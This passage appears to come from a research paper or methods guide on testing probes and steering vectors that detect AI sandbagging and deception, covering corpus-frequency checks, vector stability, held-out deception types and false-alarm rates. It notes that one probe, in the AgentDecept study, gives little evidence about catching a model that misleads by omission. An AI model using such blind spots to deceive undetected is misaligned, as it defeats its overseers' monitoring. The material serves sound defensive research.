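A practitioner can start by searching an open corpus to estimate how often the concept appears in training data. The search should cover descriptions of the behavior as well as its name, since a term like "sandbagging" can also refer to flood defenses. A low count is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the probe or steering vector will fail.

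A simple way to test a steering vector is to build it twice, from separate halves of the examples, and compare the results. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from 200 or more were almost identical. A stable vector can still be unreliable, because even the average of scattered differences eventually stabilizes, so it is worth measuring the agreement between pairs of examples too. If the concept has a one-word answer, Billa's score is a quick screen. Steering is unlikely to work if the score is below 0.05 at every layer, and is probably worth trying if it is above 0.1. Practitioners should search over layers and strengths before giving up on a vector, and report the share of inputs that move the wrong way along with the average effect.

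The most useful test for probes leaves whole kinds of deception out of training. If the probe fails on one of them, the next step is to train a second probe directly on that kind and test it on examples from a different source, with the frequency controls described earlier. If the second probe succeeds, that would suggest the first one failed to transfer. If it fails too, researchers can compare the behavior with a more common counterpart, such as a student, rather than an AI, failing an exam on purpose. If only the AI version fails with the same number of examples and the same search, rarity becomes a more plausible explanation.

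The probe also has to work at an acceptable false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims, and it had an AUC of 0.979. It caught only 19% of the deceptive conversations when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, compared with 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These figures are based on 37 deceptive conversations. Only two other conversations in the test involved concealment or evasive wording without a false claim, so the results provide very little evidence about whether the probe would detect a model that misleads by leaving things out.

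False alarms are a bigger problem when the behavior a probe detects is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 19% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 responses, it would flag 19 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.
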